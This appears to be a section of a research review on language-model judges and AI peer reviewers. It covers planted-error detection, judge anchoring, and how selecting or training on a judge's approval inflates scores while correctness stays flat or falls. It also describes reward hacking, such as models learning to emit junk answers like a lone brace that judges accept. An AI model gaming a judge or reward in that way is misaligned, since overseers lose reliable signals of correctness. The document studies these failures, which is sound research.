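Human reviewers' marks combine many things, so a cleaner test is to damage a paper in a known way. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, did this with 133 accepted papers on artificial intelligence and language processing. A language model first traced how each paper's results supported its conclusions and main findings, then broke one of those links. It might turn a correlation into a causal claim, add a conclusion that no experiment supported, or shrink a result while leaving the conclusion unchanged. In one paper, it lowered a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807.

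Dycke and Gurevych compared 391 flawed versions of papers with 540 versions that had only harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout. They had twelve automatic reviewers, including GPT-4.1 and several systems built for reviewing, assess the papers. They then measured how much the reviews discussed soundness, how positive they were and what score they gave. The flaws did not have a significantly different effect from the harmless edits on any of these measures for any of the reviewers.

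The test easily detected a difference when reviews responded to the flaw. Dycke and Gurevych ran it on artificial reviews that mentioned the flaw and gave a lower score, and the effects of flaws and harmless edits differed by 1.70 standard deviations, compared with no more than 0.13 in the real reviews. This check matters because an insensitive test could also produce a null result, and the reviews varied a lot. Even after harmless edits, only 27% to 57% of the points in the two reviews of a paper overlapped.

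The flaws were mostly genuine. Human annotators judged that 90% of a sample of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, although they agreed only weakly with one another. The main reason for caution is that most of the models date from 2024.

### Newer models find many more errors

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors included misquoted citations, inconsistent numbers, faulty equations and contradictions between sections, and ranged from subtle to blatant. Each reviewer worked either from a one-sentence request for a referee report or from 978 lines of detailed instructions. These are the shares of errors found:

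| Reviewer | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

Two small models trained specifically for reviewing or error detection found less than 3% of the errors, so AI reviewers vary widely in ability. The better systems were selective in what they flagged. For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints about unaltered papers were clearly false, though complaints about mathematics were much less reliable.

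The last row of the table shows that a reviewer can miss errors even when it has the tools to find them. Claude Code, a programming agent, could run calculations and download the cited papers. With the one-sentence request, it read each astrophysics paper and wrote its report without running any code. With the detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts to check the papers' numbers and found twice as many errors, but it still never downloaded a cited paper. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which always downloads them, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%.

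Omissions remain difficult for AI reviewers to detect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and some by deleting it. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed the preregistration details and the authors' statement that they had reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged either omission. This agrees with Waks and Glocker's finding that models detect contradictions far more often than gaps.

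Planted errors may differ from the ones researchers make. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) collected 83 published papers with 91 real errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used 26 of the mathematics and computer science papers from that collection, containing 29 errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of these errors in a single reading. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. The best result in the 2025 study was 21.1%, but its grading was stricter, so better models account for only part of the rise.

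Jayaram and colleagues observed that a model that reads a paper only once is more likely to accept a complicated mathematical claim without examining it than a model that follows a longer procedure. In one paper, the single reading missed a false statement, while the longer procedure produced a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

These detection rates are encouraging, but they don't show that a judge would select the right paper, because none of the three teams measured whether finding an error lowered the paper's score. A judge can describe a problem accurately and still give a high rating, as GPT-5.4 did when it approved the speech proposal.

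### A judge that could have solved the problem

Zhou studied this failure in a setting where the judge plainly had the necessary ability. The judge, Qwen3-4B, solved about 93% of a set of school arithmetic problems when it worked alone. It then assessed answers from a model that had to respond without written reasoning and was usually wrong. That model had also trained on the judge's verdicts, so its wrong answers were unusually convincing. Zhou varied only how the judge reached its decision:

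| Procedure | Judge sees the answer | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Score the answer | Yes | 89% |
| Solve the problem again, reject if uncertain, then score | Yes | 71.9% |
| Write "My answer: ..." first, accept only if the two match | Yes | 1.2% |
| Solve the problem unseen, accept only if the two match | No | 1.0–1.2% |

The first three rows come from a 128-problem test, so 1.2% is probably a single wrong answer. The last row comes from 1,319 problems. The judge also accepted 97% of the correct answers in that test, so it wasn't just rejecting more answers overall. A different judge, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted 3.5% of wrong answers when it had to write its own answer first.

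Zhou's explanation is *anchoring*. A judge that can see an answer tends to rate how plausible it looks, and an instruction to recompute doesn't reliably change that. The important step is for the judge to commit to its own answer before comparing the two. Hiding the original answer isn't necessary, since the third procedure leaves it visible.

The reply format may also explain the high figure in the second row. Zhou's standard judge had to give its score before its explanation, in a reply of at most 256 tokens (around 200 words). If the recomputing judge used the same format, it may have given its score before writing out any calculation. The shown answer might then have misled it, or it might never have solved the problem. Distinguishing these possibilities would require giving both judges the same room for written work. In either case, a judge that is asked to check an answer may not do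 so.

### The independence bound

Suppose a judge works out its own answer without any influence from the candidate's, and accepts the candidate only if the two match exactly. When the candidate is wrong, a match means that the judge has made the same mistake. This can't happen more often than the judge is wrong, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s

where s is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the candidate got wrong. Zhou calls this the *independence bound*. With s = 0.93, the judge should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. It will usually accept fewer, because two solvers who both make mistakes often arrive at different numbers.

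The judge that Zhou told to recompute accepted 71.9%, ten times the bound, so it can't have reached its verdicts by solving each problem independently and comparing the answers. The 93% is an average over all the problems, and the judge may do worse on those that the other model got wrong. But even if all its mistakes fell on those problems, about 70% of the 128, its error rate there would be only 10%.

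Zhou uses the excess, Δ, to derive a minimum for the information that must have passed from the candidate's answer into the judge's own. That minimum is 2Δ², which here is 2 × (0.719 − 0.07)² = 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits. This assumes that the judge solved the problem and compared answers, as instructed. If it skipped the calculation, the excess still shows that its verdict wasn't independent, but the figure in bits has no clear meaning.

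Staying below the bound proves much less. A judge that rejects everything has a false-positive rate of zero without having solved anything.

### What would have to hold for papers?

Grade-school problems suit this method because the question contains everything needed to find the answer, and the answer is a single number. But to independently check an empirical paper's claim that a new learning-rate schedule improves accuracy, the judge would have to run the experiment or predict the result from prior knowledge.

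Predictions give much weaker protection. If a judge predicts such results correctly 60% of the time, it would accept 40% of wrong papers, the most the bound allows, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer and a mistaken judge therefore always agrees with a mistaken paper. If it is equally accurate when the paper is right, it also accepts 60% of correct papers. These are the rates in the earlier accept/reject example, where correctness couldn't rise above 39% however many candidates the system compared. A judge that relies on predictions would also reject correct papers whose results are surprising.

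The judge also has to decide whether a paper's claim matches its results. Checking whether two numbers are equal is simple, but a claim like "improves accuracy" only partly matches a result like "scored 0.6 points higher over three runs." The judge has to decide whether the match is close enough, and the paper's wording can influence that decision too.

Finally, the judge and the author may make the same mistakes, particularly if they are similar models trained on the same literature. The bound still holds, but it doesn't protect against shared errors. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports a programming task in which the judge's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed inputs. In one of two runs, the selected programs ended up with exactly the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's solution.

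The conditions are easier to meet for parts of a paper. A judge can recalculate a percentage, rederive an equation, or work out which conclusions a table supports before reading the paper's interpretation. In the learning-rate example, it could look at the three accuracies for each schedule, write down that the difference is about the size of the noise, and only then read that the schedule "consistently improves accuracy". Zhou does not extend the method to open-ended work and leaves that for future research. Even if it works there, a judge that starts from the reported numbers will still miss errors in those numbers.

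## What happens to correctness as selection pressure rises?

A judge that misses errors does limited harm when it reads one piece of work at a time, but when a system keeps whatever the judge approves, the missed errors accumulate in the selected work. To measure this effect, an experimenter has to select more strongly on the judge's score and track correctness with a separate check that doesn't influence selection.

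Zhou tested this on computer programs and school arithmetic, and Yang and Shi tested it on research hypotheses. In Zhou's experiments, the judge's approval rose steeply while correctness barely changed. In Yang and Shi's experiments, correctness fell by roughly half to two thirds.

### Choosing among sixteen programs

Zhou took 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, and had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 programs for each. The same model then judged each program, reading it with the problem and accepting or rejecting it. Zhou also ran all 1,920 programs on unit tests that the model never saw. For each N up to 16, Zhou averaged the results over every possible set of N programs, picking one at random whenever the judge accepted several.

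| | One program | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 47% | 88% |
| Passes the tests | 27% | 29% |
| Judge-truth gap | 20 points | 59 points |

The gap nearly tripled, almost entirely because approval rose. The 95% confidence interval for the final gap is 51 to 67 points, and freshly generated sets of programs gave similar results.

The rise in correctness of only two points is a little surprising, because the judge could somewhat distinguish correct programs from wrong ones when it judged them singly. In a separate count, where 30% of the programs were correct, it accepted 88% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. If the 16 programs for each problem had been independent draws from such a pool, about 46% of the winners would have passed the tests.

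A likely explanation is that programs for the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. A small model may solve some problems on almost every attempt and others on none, in which case the judge's choice of program makes no difference. The approval figures fit this explanation. For 12% of the problems, the judge accepted none of the 16 programs, which would almost never happen if its verdicts were independent. Landesberg found a similar weakness with chatbot answers, where much of a judge's apparent skill came from differences between prompts. Another possible explanation is that the judge can't tell correct programs from incorrect ones for the same problem.

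Zhou then had other models judge the same programs. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3-8B, still had a gap of 38 points with 16 candidates. Llama-3.1-8B's gap was −11 points under strict instructions, because it rejected many correct programs, and +72 points under more lenient ones.

The programs and their test results were identical in both cases, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how readily a judge accepts programs. A developer could shrink the gap by making the judge stricter, even if the judge became no better at picking correct programs. The pass rate of the winning programs is more informative, and it hardly changed for Zhou's original judge.

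A similar gap appeared in competition mathematics. When the model Ministral-3-8B judged its own answers to 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school contest, the gap reached 35 points with 16 candidates. This evidence is weaker because almost a third of the outputs had no readable final answer.

### Training on the judge's approval

In Zhou's other main experiment, a model answered school arithmetic problems, judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts, an arrangement called *self-play*.

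Each round used 128 training questions. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each question and then scored them without seeing the correct answer. When it accepted one answer and rejected another, Zhou paired the two and trained the model to make the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The model had to answer without written reasoning, so there were plenty of wrong answers for it to accept or reject as the judge.

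The hidden check tested whether answers exactly matched the answer key on 1,319 questions held out from training. The key never appeared in a prompt or affected training. If the judge's approval rose without a similar rise in exact matches, the judge must have been overrating the answers.

| | Before | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
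| Judge-truth gap | 50.7 points | 73.5 points |

About two thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the judge already accepted 65% of the wrong answers. Training added the remaining 23 points. The figures after training are averages over three runs.

Training made the wrong answers themselves more acceptable to the judge. Zhou used the original model as a fixed judge, and it accepted 91% of the wrong answers produced after training, even in the run with the smallest effect.

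Length doesn't explain the increase, since the wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than before. They were tidy but contained arithmetic errors. Models that had taken no part in the training also accepted them. On 255 questions, judges from three model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) all accepted the wrong answer given after training, but had not all accepted the answer given before it. On 117 of those questions, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer.

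To check that the judge was responsible, Zhou repeated the training using the answer key to decide which answers to reward. The gap then changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by about three points. So the training method alone doesn't inflate approval.

With so few questions and no written reasoning, the model's arithmetic accuracy rose only slightly even under a perfect reward. A large improvement probably wasn't possible, so the flat accuracy under the judge's reward doesn't mean that the judge prevented one.

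Further training had little additional effect. In five-round runs, approval rose to about 90% and stayed there, while accuracy on a smaller set of 128 questions showed no clear change.

### How accuracy limits the gap

The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a starting accuracy of 20.9% allowed a gap of 79 points, and self-play came within six points of that. This bound holds by arithmetic when accuracy and approval come from the same outputs, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It becomes a testable prediction when it uses the accuracy from before training, because the gap could exceed that limit if training made the answers worse.

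The bound does explain why some settings are much more exposed than others:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, no written reasoning (4 billion parameters) | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Arithmetic, no written reasoning (8 billion) | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Arithmetic variants, with written reasoning (4 billion) | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
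| TruthfulQA, factual questions (4 billion) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

When accuracy is high, the gap can be small even if the judge is poor. In the setting with written reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after self-play, and the gap was small only because few answers were wrong.

The generator's accuracy matters, not the nominal difficulty of the problems. On the two hardest levels of a standard mathematics benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 64% of problems correctly when it could reason in writing, and the gap before any training was only 8.6 points.

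Research is often closer to the exposed end of this range. When a system proposes new hypotheses, many of them are likely to be false. Nobody knows the share in advance, so it's impossible to calculate the largest possible gap for a real research system, but there is no reason to assume it's small.

### Some runs show no inflation

When Zhou repeated the self-play with another model, Gemma-3-12B, the result depended on the run. The five runs differed only in their random seed:

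| Run | Judge approves | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% → 81% | 24% → 23% |
| 2 | 66% → 86% | 24% → 23% |
| 3 | 65% → 60% | 24% → 23% |
| 4 | 65% → 82% | 24% → 25% |
| 5 | 65% → 64% | 24% → 24% |

Approval rose sharply in three runs and not at all in the other two. In those three, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The outputs also grew so long that at least 40% of them hit the length limit, compared with 14% before. The reverse happened with Qwen's accepted errors, so output length isn't a reliable warning sign. A team that trained once and got run 3 or run 5 might wrongly conclude that its judge was safe.

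In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied when such exploitation begins. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a judge model deciding whether each answer was correct. The judges could see the right answer, yet some often accepted obvious junk, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers first taught the small model to produce 14 kinds of junk occasionally, then trained it for 300 steps to see whether any kind became more common.

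Junk answers took over to a measurable degree in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, which the untrained model solved 16.6% of the time. On easy problems, which it solved 76.1% of the time, this happened in none of 12 runs. Low accuracy therefore exposed the system here too, but for a different reason than in Zhou's bound. The training method samples eight answers to each problem and rewards an accepted answer by how much it stands out from the other seven. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight, each accepted answer gets a reward of

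√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Each accepted answer earns a reward of about 2.5 when the judge accepts one answer in eight, but only about 0.5 when it accepts six. On a hard problem, a junk answer that passes is often the only one that does, so training reinforces it strongly.

Lyu and colleagues could also predict which trick would spread first. They multiplied how often the model produced each trick by how often the judge accepted it, to get the number of rewards it would earn per step. The trick with the highest number spread first in all 12 runs. Each successful trick had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it took off. At a constant rate, a trick that earns four rewards per step would collect 400 in 100 steps, while one that earns half a reward per step would need 800 steps, more than any of these runs lasted. A developer who increases the pressure may therefore see no problem for a long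 time before one appears.

Only 19 of about 175,000 answers were junk before Lyu and colleagues added more, and training without the added examples never led to exploitation. Overconfident prose is far more common in research writing than a lone brace is in mathematics. If rarity delays exploitation in research too, a system trained on a judge's score would start exploiting a preference for confident prose much sooner, but nobody tested this in these runs.

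### Hypotheses with known answers

Programs and arithmetic answers only loosely resemble research. Yang and Shi's work was closer to research, because their models proposed hypotheses about how neural networks behave. Each hypothesis was about one of two published tables of results.

One table, NAS-Bench-201, lists the accuracy of 15,625 small network designs on three image-recognition datasets. Each design has six connections, each with one of five operations, including "none", which removes the connection. The other table, HPOBench, covers 30,000 combinations of five settings for a simple network, with results on three datasets.

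Each hypothesis was a claim that a certain change to a network helps more, or less, when some condition holds. One was that putting a 3×3 convolution on connection 2 has a lower effect on accuracy when connection 0 is missing. To check it, Yang and Shi averaged the effect of the change over all designs without connection 0, did the same for all designs with it, and subtracted.

The differences were −1.93, −2.73 and −2.57 percentage points on the three datasets. All three were in the right direction, but a claim about this table counted as true only if every difference was at least 2 points. The first fell 0.07 points short, so the claim counted as false.

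Under these rules, 198 of the 1,740 possible claims about NAS-Bench-201 are true (11%), as are 41 of the 296 about HPOBench (14%). The models did far better than chance. When Yang and Shi asked for ten hypotheses in one call, 69% to 90% were true. The models may have partly memorized the public tables, but that would affect every way of asking equally.

### Tuning a harness to the judge's ratings

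When Yang and Shi tuned their harness to a judge's score, the generator was Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rated each set of ten hypotheses from 1 to 10 for novelty and again for quality. After tuning the harness on NAS-Bench-201, they applied it unchanged to two other generators, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and to the other table. Each figure below comes from 24 new runs. The arrows go from asking directly to using the tuned harness:

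| Table | Generator | Claims that are true | Judge's rating (2 to 20) | True but unexpected claims per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Sonnet | 79% → 43% | – | 3.5 → 4.3 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Opus | 87% → 28% | 8.3 → 8.9 | 7.0 → 2.8 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT | 69% → 26% | 8.0 → 8.6 | 4.1 → 2.6 |
| HPOBench | Sonnet | 82% → 43% | 8.1 → 9.2 | 5.3 → 4.3 |
| HPOBench | Opus | 90% → 42% | 8.2 → 10.0 | 5.4 → 4.3 |
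| HPOBench | GPT | 89% → 35% | 8.3 → 8.6 | 3.3 → 3.5 |

Precision fell by 46% to 68%, while the judge's rating rose by only 0.3 to 1.8 points. Yang and Shi had predicted both changes before the runs. The harness's precision fell by more than a fifth for every generator under all 11 definitions of truth they tried, so near misses like the one above don't explain the result.

The harness's instructions show how this happened. The optimizer model had written a ban on two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious". One kind says that a change helps more when it replaces a particular current setting, for instance a weak one. The other uses a condition that leaves the changed part of the network without any function. These kinds of claim are obvious partly because they are so often true. The next table shows how the mix of claims changed for Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201:

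| Condition in the claim | True among all possible claims | Share when asked directly | Share with tuned harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current value of the setting being changed | 27.5% | 68% | 3% |
| Another connection is missing | 17.3% | 28% | 23% |
| Anything else | 6.7% | 3% | 74% |

The middle row covers more than the ban did, so many such claims remained. The tuned harness also used a rule to choose ten claims from a pool of 20, favouring those on which "an informed expert could plausibly bet on either direction". A claim like that has at best about an even chance of being true, and a lower chance if there may be no consistent effect in either direction.

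In an earlier set of 72 runs, the judge gave higher novelty ratings to claims that other models rated unlikely (a correlation of −0.58 with their estimated probability) and higher quality ratings to sets with more true claims (+0.53). So the judge did respond to truth, but the harness could raise the total score by gaining more in novelty than it lost in quality.

The change in the mix of claims can't account for the whole loss. On HPOBench, all the tuned harness's claims fell into the "anything else" category, and 35% to 43% of them were true. When Yang and Shi requested claims directly, 80% to 96% of those in that category were true. The harness was therefore also choosing worse claims within the same category. On NAS-Bench-201, direct requests produced too few claims in this category for a comparison.

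The tuned harness had a lower success rate, and for the most part it didn't produce more surprising truths either. More of them might have justified the lower rate, since obvious truths are arguably of little use to science. The last column of the results table counts surprising truths, meaning true claims to which a panel of other models had given less than a 50% chance. The tuned harness produced fewer of these in four of the six comparisons, and less than one extra per run in the other two.

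Yang and Shi also had the optimizer tune a harness for the number of true claims instead of the judge's score. In eight runs, precision stayed about the same as with direct requests, but the claims became more predictable. As with Zhou's training on the answer key, the loss of truth disappeared when the judge's score was removed. Another optimizer run in the same testbed produced a selection step that raised the number of true claims beyond what other models predicted.

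### Did the judge respond to the claims or to the writing?

The tuned harness also required the generator to justify each hypothesis in one sentence, naming a mechanism and explaining why the opposite result was also plausible. The judge might have been rewarding these explanations rather than the hypotheses.

Yang and Shi therefore removed the explanations and had Opus judge all 288 sets again. Opus still clearly preferred the tuned harness's sets in four of the six comparisons. The preference came from its ratings of novelty, not quality. This suggests that the choice of claims, and not only the writing style, influenced the judge's preference.

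In a further round of judging with the original text, the explanations added 1.2 points to the harness's advantage for Sonnet and for Opus on HPOBench. For GPT on NAS-Bench-201, the advantage was larger without them. Ratings of a single set varied greatly from one judging to the next, so only the averages mean much.

GPT-6 Astra then judged the same sets. It rated the tuned harness higher for novelty and lower for quality in all six comparisons, and the totals rose by at most 0.33 points. Much of the rise in the score was therefore specific to the judge used for tuning. GPT's lower quality ratings also suggest that a judge can detect something wrong with these claims, but adding the two ratings hides the drop in quality.

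The tuned harness's hypotheses look more interesting, so a reader could prefer them however confidently they are worded. Telling the judge to ignore the writing would therefore not help much.

### Flat and falling correctness

Both results fit the simple model of a judge's score. Among Zhou's programs for the same problem, the score apparently had almost no correlation with correctness. In Yang and Shi's experiment, the judge gave higher scores to novel claims, which were less likely to be true.

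The wording of the task probably contributed to the difference. Zhou's judges had to say whether an answer was correct, whereas Yang and Shi's judge had to rate novelty and quality and was not asked how likely the claims were to be true. Precision therefore fell partly because the task rewarded novelty, which conflicts with truth. Even a judge that detected errors perfectly could have given unlikely claims high marks for novelty. This makes the result weaker evidence about judges' ability, but it is still relevant because AI reviewers and hypothesis tournaments routinely reward novelty.

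If correctness stays flat as selection pressure rises, the gap between approval and correctness grows until the judge approves nearly everything. Extra candidates waste computing power and give users false confidence, but the selected work is no worse than a candidate picked at random. If correctness falls, more pressure could lower it further, until the selected claims are no better than random ones. In a small additional test on an unpublished table, the tuned harness reached that point, with precision falling from 40% to 3%, about the share of all possible claims that are true there. Yang and Shi report this test for completeness and don't rely on it.

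Only Zhou's experiments show the gap growing with selection pressure, because they measured it at several levels of pressure. Yang and Shi compared an untuned harness with a tuned one, so their results show that precision fell, but not whether it fell all at once or gradually over the rounds, or whether a fourth round would have lowered it further. They also tuned only one harness to the judge, in one optimizer run. As they acknowledge, this shows that such tuning can reduce precision, but not how often it does.

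The amounts of pressure are hard to compare as well. The optimizer tried nine changes to the harness, fewer than the 16 programs per problem in Zhou's experiment, but did far more damage, probably because a written instruction affects every later claim. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes a related point about training, selection and prompt revision. A method's vulnerability depends on where the judge's errors lie and whether the method can reach them, as well as on how far it moves the outputs.

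### Evidence from research plans

The measurements of correctness at several levels of selection pressure come from code and mathematics. For research claims checked against known results, the only evidence is Yang and Shi's before-and-after comparison, which used claims much narrower than a typical research idea. Another experiment followed research outputs throughout training but did not check whether they were correct.

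*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write research plans. A frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-30B, graded each plan against requirements taken from a published paper. The model writing the plans couldn't see these requirements. In early tests the plans became much longer, so the team limited them to 750 words.

The grader's scores kept rising throughout training. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, graded the same plans, but its scores stopped keeping up after about 120 steps. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have misled the weaker grader. The two graders disagreed most clearly about cost and effort, with the weaker one rating the plans as increasingly efficient and the stronger one rating them as less efficient.

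The team chose the version from step 100, before the scores diverged. Machine-learning experts compared the trained model's plans with the untrained model's for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons and expected better results from them in 73%. But they found it clearer how to carry them out in only 44%, and judged them more feasible in only 36%.

Moderate training on a judge's score therefore seems to have improved the plans in the experts' opinion, a more favourable result than Zhou's or Yang and Shi's. The judge here had a specific list of requirements to check, which may have helped. But nobody carried out the plans, so it's unclear whether they would have led to better research. The experts also saw only plans from step 100, so we don't know whether they would have noticed the later decline that the stronger model's scores suggest.

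## When does choosing by a language model improve correctness?

The harness that Yang and Shi tuned to a judge's ratings lost roughly half to two thirds of its precision. Another harness from the same study also let a language model choose, but it did better than asking for claims directly.

### Drafting thirty claims and keeping ten

Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted 30 claims about NAS-Bench-201, the table of small network designs, and then chose ten of them in a separate call. Its instructions were to keep claims that it considered at least 55% likely to be true but expected other models to rate below 50%. Because this rule is based on truth rather than a quality score, the model was supposed to drop any claim it doubted, however interesting the claim looked.

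A system can raise its precision simply by proposing obvious claims, so Yang and Shi also measured how far the claims exceeded expectations. Two other Claude models, Haiku and Opus, estimated how likely each possible claim was to be true without seeing the results, and Yang and Shi calibrated these estimates against the table. The excess truth of a run is

R = Σ (T − π)

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the calibrated estimate. A true claim with an estimate of 30% adds 0.7, while a true claim with an estimate of 95% adds only 0.05. A false claim with an estimate of 95% subtracts 0.95. A run scores zero if its claims hold exactly as often as the other models expected.

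These are the averages over 24 runs for each method:

| How the ten claims were chosen | Claims that are true | Excess truth per run |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request for ten | 79% | 1.10 |
| At random from the 30 drafts | 75% | 1.32 |
| Those most likely to be true | 82% | 0.91 |
| Those the model believes but expects others to doubt | 83% | 2.87 |

The two-stage harness gained 1.77 claims per run over direct requests. Drafting more claims can't explain the gain, because choosing at random from the same drafts gave only 1.32 claims per run, and none of 5,000 random draws reached the harness's 2.87.

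The plainer instruction, to keep the claims most likely to be true, did about as well on correctness alone. Each instruction raised precision by seven or eight points over a random choice from its own drafts. The plainer one scored poorly on excess truth because it kept claims that the other models also rated as likely to be true. The comparison with direct requests is less certain because their precision was 79% in the first batch but 74% in a second.

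Yang and Shi don't know how the selection works. When they separately asked Sonnet for the probability of each claim, its answers distinguished true drafts from false ones no better than chance, and it rated most of the claims it had kept below 55%. Seeing all 30 drafts together may have helped Sonnet choose, but Yang and Shi didn't test this.

The evidence is also narrow. Yang and Shi confirmed the gain with one generator on one table, after picking this harness out of 19 evaluations. The 240 claims it kept included only 93 different ones. Avoiding one popular false claim contributed most to the gain, and that claim, about a 3×3 convolution, missed the threshold for truth by 0.07 points. Without the ten claims that contributed most, the advantage over direct requests falls from 1.77 to 0.07. This check is harsh because removing the most helpful claims necessarily shrinks the gain. Resampling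 the claims along with the runs is fairer and gives a 90% interval of 0.38 to 3.30. Under this resampling, the gain is no longer statistically significant when measured against Sonnet's own estimates instead of the other models'.

When Yang and Shi applied the same rule to claims from GPT-6 Astra, it beat the likely-true rule on NAS-Bench-201 but not on HPOBench, the other table. The result shows that a language model's choice can improve correctness, but this instruction may not work elsewhere.

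### How much of the possible gain does a judge capture?

A judge's choice can be better than a random one and still waste most of what the candidates offer. Landesberg measures this with the *recovery rate*:

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best candidate − quality of a random pick)

Recovery is 0% for a judge that does only as well as chance and 100% for a perfect one. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, which average 0.74. A judge that gives all four the same score has a recovery of 0% on average, but one that always picks the second-best answer has a recovery of −27%, because the best answer pulls the average above 0.70.

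The same measure applies to Yang and Shi's selection step. A pool of 30 drafts contained about 22 true claims, so a perfect selector could nearly always have chosen ten true ones. Selection raised precision from about 75% to 83%, which is roughly 31% of the possible gain.

In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 chose among four chatbot answers to each prompt. Recovery was only 21.0%, because GPT-5's scores correlated weakly with quality among answers to the same prompt and were tied for two thirds of the pairs of such answers. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

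Other judges did much better. Landesberg compared five of them on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The share of the possible gain that a judge captures broadly follows its correlation with the reference score within a prompt, and the best judge captured more than two thirds. Stronger models may capture more. But the reference is a quality score, so a judge can agree with it by sharing the preferences reflected in it as well as by recognizing correct answers.

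The format of the question also matters. On 7,000 pairs of answers, Landesberg had GPT-5 either score each answer separately or read both and say which was better:

| Method | Ties | Better answer chosen, counting a tie as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

When the judge's separate scores for two answers were tied but their reference scores differed, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so the judge could evidently detect many differences that were missing from its separate scores. The 7,000 pairs include 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, which makes recovery higher than it would be among similar answers.

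This case is also easy because each choice is between only two answers. For choices among four answers, Landesberg's results conflict. Recovery was 51% when combining whichever pairwise verdicts were available, compared with 21% for separate scores. But in a stricter test that compared every answer with every other and accounted for the tokens used, direct comparison did worse than separate scores, with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small pilot with GPT-5.

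In another pilot, all the answers to a prompt came from the same generator, which is closer to what a research system does. The judge's overall correlation with the reference was 0.70, yet recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the true figure could be quite different, but a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee a useful choice.

### Picking the sound run from a set

Research agents produce a final report and a long record of their searches, reasoning and tool use. *Time to REFLECT* tested whether judges prefer a sound record or report to one with a single inserted fault. A language model edited one step or passage to add the fault, for instance a misreading of a source, and left the rest unchanged. Two annotators confirmed that the fault was present in the edited version and absent from the original.

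Each of the 472 pairs contained an original and a faulty version, and a judge succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The best of 14 judges succeeded on 45.7% of pairs with reasoning faults, 54.5% of those with tool-use faults and 47.5% of those with faulty reports. Ties count as failures, so a rate below 50% doesn't mean that the judge did worse than a coin toss. A system that broke ties at random would pick the original more often than these rates.

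The judge succeeded even less often when it had to pick the original from among faulty versions, especially when it compared the long records instead of the shorter final reports. Using the agent's record to check its conclusions therefore gives the judge more evidence but also a harder task.

Judges did better when they scored individual steps or passages. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37% to 56% on reasoning faults and from 38% to 55% on reports. Apparently, the judge could detect the faults, but they had too little influence on a single score for the whole record.

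These faults are small by design, and real candidates often differ much more. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to the sets of four, GPT-5's recovery rose from 21% to 67%. A judge may therefore be very good at rejecting very poor drafts even if it can't reliably rank sixteen competent ones.

### The case for AI reviewers

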